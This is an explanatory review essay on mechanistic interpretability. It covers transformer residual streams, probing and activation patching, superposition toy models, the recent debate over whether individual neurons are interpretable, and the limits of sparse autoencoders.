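# What mechanistic interpretability has found inside neural networks, and whether language, vision and code models come to represent things alike

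## What a neural network holds inside, and what counts as explaining it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers and operations inside it. It is needed because engineers choose a network's architecture, its training data and the procedure that adjusts it, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network tells a dog from a cat or completes a sentence. Training produces those rules, encoded in millions or billions of numbers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) test understanding of these mechanisms by whether it lets a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as controlling it.

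*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces what is now called mechanistic interpretability to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. A related question is whether two networks that start from different random numbers, or learn from different data, end up alike inside. "Alike" can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of a network's parts.

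### From an input to a vector

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations, the numbers the network computes inside it, change with every input.

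When a network processes an image, a layer with 500 neurons produces a list of 500 activations. This list is a vector, which is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a 500-dimensional space. The vector is the network's representation of the image at that layer, though "representation" can also mean the space of all such vectors. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the term, urges researchers to specify which conception of representation they mean. In the minimal sense used here, a vector counts as a representation whether or not the network uses what it contains.

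Current language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, the embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

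h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream. The last vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything that any component wrote, and this is why researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can draw on. The dot product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add) determines how much weight that position gets, and the head copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and each typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in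 large ones. Researchers associate MLP layers with transforming features and recalling facts. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token.

The angle between two vectors matters because every reading of the stream begins with dot products against fixed weights, and a dot product depends on the angle:

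u · v = |u| |v| cos θ

Two vectors of equal length and nearly the same direction produce nearly the same response in every component that reads them, so the rest of the network treats the two inputs nearly alike. If treating "sofa" and "couch" alike improves predictions on the training data, giving them vectors at a small angle is a simple way to do it. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so direction matters more than length. What the network treats as similar may not match what a person would. The dot product is also the usual way to measure a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally. If the feature corresponds to a direction φ, then φ · h gives roughly how strongly it is present.

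Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, though the angles between vectors stay the same. (This doesn't apply to the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.) There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to match number by number, so a comparison between them has to use properties that rotation preserves, such as angles or distances.

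### Representation, computation and behaviour

What a network represents, how it computes and how it behaves are separate matters, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. A network's behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs, and two systems can behave the same way while working quite differently inside. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes the point in the terms of the vision scientist David Marr: a model may match people at the computational level, by solving the same task, while using different representations or search strategies at the algorithmic level.

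A network can also represent information that it never uses in its computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from brains and language models. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require.

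A full explanation has to connect all this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of a network's internal variables and causal pathways. The description must identify specific parts, show how they combine, predict behaviour on new examples and be testable by interventions. It always applies to one behaviour and one distribution of examples. A claim about which parts complete a particular kind of sentence therefore has about the right scope, while a claim to understand the whole model is usually too broad.

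### What each kind of evidence can prove

The easiest method is to feed a network many inputs and look at the ones that most activate a given unit, but the results can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried it on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from novels showed characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, against 14% for sentences drawn at random. But the figure for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space was 82%, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Sentences with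 similar content cluster together in that space, so almost any direction leads to a group of similar sentences, and the group changes with the dataset because each dataset fills a different part of the space. A list of top inputs shows only that a unit goes with a pattern in one dataset, which makes it a source of hypotheses about the unit.

A linear probe reverses the procedure. The researcher first picks a property, such as part of speech, and then trains a simple classifier to predict it from the activations. Success shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that later layers use it. A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself, without much help from the representation. To guard against this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the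 real task and on the control task indicates how much the representation contributed. Failure is only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot capture. Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, though they value it for detection and as a first step.

Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a unit by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. If the behaviour collapses, the unit mattered to it, at least under those conditions, although a zero may also push the network into a state it never normally enters. If little happens, the unit may still have mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup attention heads that take over when the usual ones fail, and cite an estimate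 that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, which could make a component look less than a third as important as it is. Hu and colleagues find a parallel in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. In both cases, the experiment measures the part's contribution combined with how the rest of the system responds to losing it.

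Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in activations from a second input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ in one word and have different answers, Paris and Rome. The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and notes the output. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the output of one component, such as one MLP layer at the position of the landmark's name, with the values saved from the Louvre run. The rest of the run proceeds as usual. If the output shifts towards Paris, that component carried information about which landmark the sentence names, and later stages used it.

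A convenient measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means the answer switched completely:

score = (patched − Colosseum) / (Louvre − Colosseum)

Suppose the difference is +5 on the Louvre prompt, −5 on the Colosseum prompt and +1 after the patch. The score is then (1 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.6. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information travels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same kind of fraction to language models that count letters, using pairs of prompts that differ in the word, the target letter or both.

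The experiment can only detect parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so it misses the parts that handle English or represent that a place name should come next. To find where the model represents the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead.

The direction of the patch also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss part of the mechanism. If the Louvre prompt is the intact one, copying its activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer "Paris", and copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. If a component responds only when two earlier ones, A and B, both supply the right signal, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting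 A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

Results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark's name with adding random noise to its embedding. The early-to-middle MLP layers looked two to five times as important with noise as with the swap, possibly because the noise put the model in an abnormal state. Even a clear patching result establishes only that a component is causally relevant on those prompts. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from the component's causal role, the operation it performs, which can be established only by further experiments designed to tell rival accounts apart. Even good accounts are incomplete, and Barez and colleagues put the share of behavioural variance that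 a circuit typically explains at 60–80%.

### The claims of *Zoom In*

Much of the current programme goes back to *Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They had spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims. They called the claims speculative and compared them to the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

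The essay's claim about features is that they are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer and often just single neurons. Its best case was a family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations, and the evidence went beyond the images that activated them most strongly. The researchers synthesised images to excite the neurons and got curves. When they rotated natural images, one detector stopped responding as the detector for the next orientation became active. They also worked out the detection procedure from the weights and rebuilt it by setting weights by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original. Neuron 221 in BERT was never tested in these ways. Not every neuron corresponded to a single feature, and the essay guessed that networks pack several features into shared neurons to save room, which it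 called superposition.

According to the claim about circuits, weights connect features into subgraphs that people can study and understand. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 uses wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. Such an account is falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

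Universality is the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in several image networks with different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a strong correlation between neurons in two networks does not show that the networks learned the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to mostly the same photographs.

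### Three senses of convergence

Universality in this form combines three different claims. Two networks may represent the same features, such as curves, negation or the colour red. They may arrange their whole representation space in the same way, placing the same pairs of items close together and the same pairs far apart, which is what most similarity scores measure. Or they may run the same algorithm, reaching their outputs by the same steps.

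Two networks can represent the same features but differ in which objects they represent as similar. Suppose two networks each represent only colour and shape, with red as +1 and blue as −1, square as +1 and circle as −1. If one network multiplies colour by 3, a red square is (3, 1), a red circle is (3, −1) and a blue square is (−3, 1). The cosine between the red square and the red circle is 0.8, and between the red square and the blue square it is −0.8. If the other network multiplies shape by 3 instead, the two cosines are swapped, so the red square is more similar to the blue square than to the red circle.

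Two networks can also arrange inputs in the same way while detecting different features. In a set of photographs where every dog is furry and nothing else is, a network that detects fur and one that detects dogs will sort the images identically. Distinguishing them would require a photograph of something like a fur rug or a hairless dog. Hu and colleagues report something comparable in sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into candidate features. Individual features can vary between separately trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy recur.

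Algorithms vary independently of both. In work that Hu and colleagues review, a circuit's procedure stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, while the components implementing it changed. Different algorithms can also produce similar representations. One network could add numbers by carrying digits and another could look sums up in a memorised table, and both could end with vectors arranged by the answer. Barez and colleagues call agreement on algorithms weak universality and agreement on representations strong universality, and they judge the weak form better supported.

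The senses also require different evidence. A similarity score computed over a shared set of items measures how alike two networks' arrangements of those items are. Showing that the networks share an algorithm requires intervening in both and getting matching effects. A high similarity score does not show whether either network uses the structure that the score detects.

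## Neurons, directions and the dispute over superposition

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is 4e:55, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that fires strongly for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, researchers can infer little about the input from the firing of one neuron. They then need some other unit to build explanations from, even though the neuron looks like the natural one because it is the smallest part of a network with its own activation.

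The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap and no choice of axes could give every feature its own. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three other possible explanations. The features might lie at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons carry two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each. The network might also represent features non-linearly, or compose its representations without using distinct features at all.

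### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, investigates when this kind of packing pays. The researchers generated artificial data so that they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. A small network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

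Each column of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every one of those directions, and b adds a constant to each result. The table WᵀW holds the dot product of every pair of directions. If two features' directions are at right angles, their entry is zero and neither feature affects the other's readout. Otherwise each feature affects the other's readout, which is called interference.

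In one example, a network is trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features are active most of the time, it gives each of the two most important features its own axis and does not represent the other three. As the features become sparser, meaning that each is more often zero, the network first represents four of them as two opposite pairs, then all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

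The arithmetic of the pentagon shows how this can work. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.809. Let every direction have a squared length of 1.447 and every entry of b be −0.447, which are the values that return a single feature at full strength exactly. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products for the five features are

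1.447, 0.447, −1.171, −1.171, 0.447

Adding b gives 1, 0, −1.618, −1.618 and 0. ReLU, a non-linear function, then replaces the negative numbers with zero, which removes all the interference and gives the correct output of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. However, a feature at half strength comes back as 0.28 rather than 0.5.

Interference is worse when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, each pushes the other's readout below zero, and both add to the readout of feature 2, which lies between them. The output is 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0, so the only feature that appears active is one that was absent from the input.

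The packing is worthwhile when features are sparse, because such collisions are then rare. Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the five is then active on 4.9% of inputs, but two or more are active on only 0.1%, so about one in fifty inputs with any active feature produces a collision. A network that kept two features on separate axes would avoid collisions but lose the other three features whenever they occurred. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would coincide on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would garble most of them.

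Large networks have much more room for superposition than a two-dimensional space does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a great many features can be almost at right angles to one another. Each active feature then interferes only slightly with the others, though the interference adds up as more features become active.

None of this proves that real networks do the same. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that the best test of their toy models was whether the predictions matched observations of polysemantic neurons. A different explanation of those neurons would therefore remove much of the evidence.

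### Features that are not directions

The toy model also assumes what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, each feature i has a fixed direction φᵢ and a single number cᵢ for its strength on a given input, and an activation vector is approximately the sum of all of them:

h ≈ c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + c₃φ₃ + …

The hypothesis combines claims, some of which could be true without the others. Recovering a property along some direction with a probe supports the idea that the network represents that property linearly, but it doesn't show that the whole activation vector is a sum of such features.

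Some features can't be described by one number. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, both in arithmetic problems and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups according to the period of the wave they track. The natural way to represent a quantity n that repeats with period T is with two numbers, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which together mark a point on a circle. With a period of seven, the weekdays sit around the circle, and adding three days means turning three sevenths of the way round. A single direction can't capture this, because two different days may have the same cosine, so the meaningful unit is a plane. Other quantities may follow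 a curve through several dimensions, which makes it less clear what it would mean to compare the number of features with the number of dimensions.

### The classic examples, re-examined

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the examples that convinced the field of superposition, and that neurons themselves are mostly understandable. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

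*推翻一切！* (Gao 高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. The original researchers had relied partly on images synthesised to excite the neuron as much as possible. Because InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, the synthesis tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they helped excite the neuron. The team constrained the synthesis to stay close to the way real images activate the network, and also examined what suppressed the neuron. The team now reads 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. "V shapes" is a broad description, but it covers the flames and fireboat spray, which "cats and cars" does not.

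The other example mattered more because it was the only circuit that *Zoom In* presented as a case of superposition. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. According to Gao, experiments that traced and cut the connections suggest that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, and that their output feeds both the car circuit and the dog circuit. If so, these neurons represent one aspect of the car, while others represent different aspects. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, calls this kind of distributed representation "composition" and distinguishes it from superposition. Cammarata knows of no other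 published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to occur. His team took an early layer of InceptionV1 that all information must pass through, cut it from 480 neurons to ten, and retrained the network from scratch. According to Gao, all ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before, including one that responded to curves and rings and replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. The superposition account might have led one to expect ten jumbled neurons instead.

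This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The toy model's features are independent by design, so merging related features could not save space in that network. In photographs, curves at different angles have much in common, so merging them is a sensible way to save space. The experiment shows that a real network does merge them when space is limited. It doesn't rule out that combinations of the ten broad neurons also carry finer distinctions, as combinations of three broad colour receptors do in the human eye.

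Cammarata blames the architecture for the many deep neurons in InceptionV1 that really were hard to interpret. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Architecture would also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* judged neurons a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image classifier even older than InceptionV1.

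### Neurons in language models

Neurons in current language models usually have a gate. Each takes two dot products with the residual stream, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed output vector. Since u can be positive or negative, so can the activation, and different inputs tend to produce each sign. Researchers therefore often count a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.

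Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model, that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, but it studied an older model with weaker tools.

Much of the difference comes from a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one thing, then related things, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. Because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, the account depends on evidence that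 the responses developed in order, with "diy" appearing before "do it yourself". Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever the team has watched neurons develop.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. A small rise in average loss can hide larger damage on rare tokens, but most of the weak activations contribute little.

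Tigges and colleagues then studied what the strong activations do by tracing, for each neuron, which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were polysemantic. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways. A second model that had only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that mentions Colorado can pass it without specifying which sentences about Colorado activate the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted token by token from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text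 that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These tests require much more than finding a pattern in a neuron's top inputs, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown to be possible even for random directions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, interpreted each neuron by the vector it adds to the residual stream rather than by the text that makes it fire. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts: where the text calls for the apostle John, as the writer of a Gospel, and where it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once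 about 1% of the time or less.

This figure bears on a narrower question than Cammarata's. The John neuron counts as having a single role because of what it writes, but judged by its inputs it would still be polysemantic, so its firing remains an ambiguous sign of what an input contains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and found them generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

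Sometimes the useful unit of analysis is a small group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced its predictions on ten million prompts and looked for sets that kept appearing together. They found six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the word after "an" start with a vowel. Without them, the model's preferred continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". The predictions barely changed when the researchers kept only those six of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, plus four general-purpose ones that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six does almost nothing, because the others make up for it. Groups like this accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of twelve or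 more layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many more neurons, or groups that the method missed.

### How the answer depends on the threshold

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number kept rose about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared, to different degrees, in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

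| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share kept was about 18% rather than 8%, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together.

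A model could need 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a clear role, so these numbers are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job. But they weaken the step from "sparse" to "easy to understand", because a complete account of even one prediction would have a very large number of parts. They also matter for whether researchers can justifiably ignore weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse substitutes trained to imitate an MLP layer. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Tigges and colleagues can reply that the weaker activations hardly affect their model's predictions, but that reply is much less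 convincing for the smallest Gemma model, which needs more than a third of its neurons on each token.

What counts as one job is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that responds more weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines. It could have one job, "the *Titanic* and its era", or several related ones. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on such choices and says that it matters more why things share a neuron. That seems right, since superposition predicts arbitrary combinations and recursive generalization predicts related ones. But people or models judge whether the things are related after seeing what the neuron responds to, and they are good at finding connections. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

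The choice of text also matters, because a neuron with one clear function in encyclopaedia articles may have a different one in other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most needed where models behave unexpectedly, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

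Individual neurons also seem to lack some fine-grained features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, looking for units that respond to each one. The text that most activated the best unit for a phrase contained that phrase in 75.6% of cases when the units were transcoder features, and almost never when they were neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. This is roughly what one would expect if a network with too few neurons represented rare, specific features through combinations of neurons.

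### What remains of the superposition argument

The mathematics of the toy model is undisputed. Packing features into overlapping directions reduces error if the features are sparse, independent and more numerous than the available dimensions. But the inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition among those neurons has lost support, because the few examples it rested on now have other explanations.

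The case for superposition is better in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons across 32 layers all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, there would be 112 output vectors for every dimension, so most of them could not be at right angles to one another. Many neurons may duplicate each other's output, so the number of distinct features could be far smaller than the number of neurons, but it would have to be more than a hundred times smaller for each feature to have its own dimension in the stream.

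The toy model is also more like the stream than like an MLP layer. Its ReLU acts on the output, and nothing non-linear acts on the compressed vector h, so h, like the stream, has no privileged axes. To study an MLP layer, researchers can now reasonably start with its neurons, but the stream has no neurons, so they still need a way to find its directions.

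## Sparse autoencoders and translators from activations to text

The main tool for finding directions in the residual stream has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, which has more directions than the vector has dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these directions might match the network's features.

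An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a list of strengths z, one for each direction. The decoder converts the strengths back into a vector x̂, which should be close to x:

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

Each column of the table D is one of the learned directions. Training adjusts A, D and the constants a and d to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Training also keeps every direction at length one, because otherwise it could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Researchers call each entry of z a latent. A latent is a candidate feature, and may not correspond to anything the network uses.

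Suppose that x is (3, 4), that d is zero and that the SAE has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The strengths (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct x exactly, so only the penalty differs. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first list and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. An encoder with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 1.6) and constants −3, −4 and −5 would produce the second list, since the three totals are 3 − 3 = 0, 4 − 4 = 0 and 3.6 + 6.4 − 5 = 5.

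That answer is right if the network has a single feature in the third direction. But if the network was combining "red" at strength 3 with "square" at strength 4, and red squares are common enough to get their own latent, the SAE's output includes a "red square" feature that the network doesn't have. The penalty also makes the strengths too low. Reporting 4.95 instead of 5 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. A common variant called TopK, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a transformer trained on recordings of neurons, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

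Two papers by Anthropic made the method prominent. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) extracted about 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. It also tested latents by steering, which means adding to an activation while the model runs. When the researchers held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs* found a single "anger" latent in GPT-2 XL that steered better than an existing anger vector, but had mixed results when steering toward weddings.

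### Tests that lowered expectations

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. They then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the latent will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The copies could not predict text. For 100 latents from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions, then used them to judge which highlighted words in other passages had activated the latent.

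In the largest model tested, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained network. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the random copies scored well because a word normally starts from the same vector every time, even in a random network. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "trainers", for example, that is very easy to describe.

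However, latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the average score is not sufficient evidence, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

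Another test was whether SAEs find the same features twice. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same network, with the same data in the same order, differing only in their random initial weights. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 30% of 131,000 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

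Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Any single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents. SAEs with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement between smaller SAEs with the penalty. Longer training increased agreement and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

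If two SAEs on one network share less than half of their latents, a similar mismatch between SAEs on two networks is no evidence that the networks differ. Agreement between SAEs can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose point out that a study matching latents between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models used public SAEs that all started from the same random numbers, which probably made their latents easier to match.

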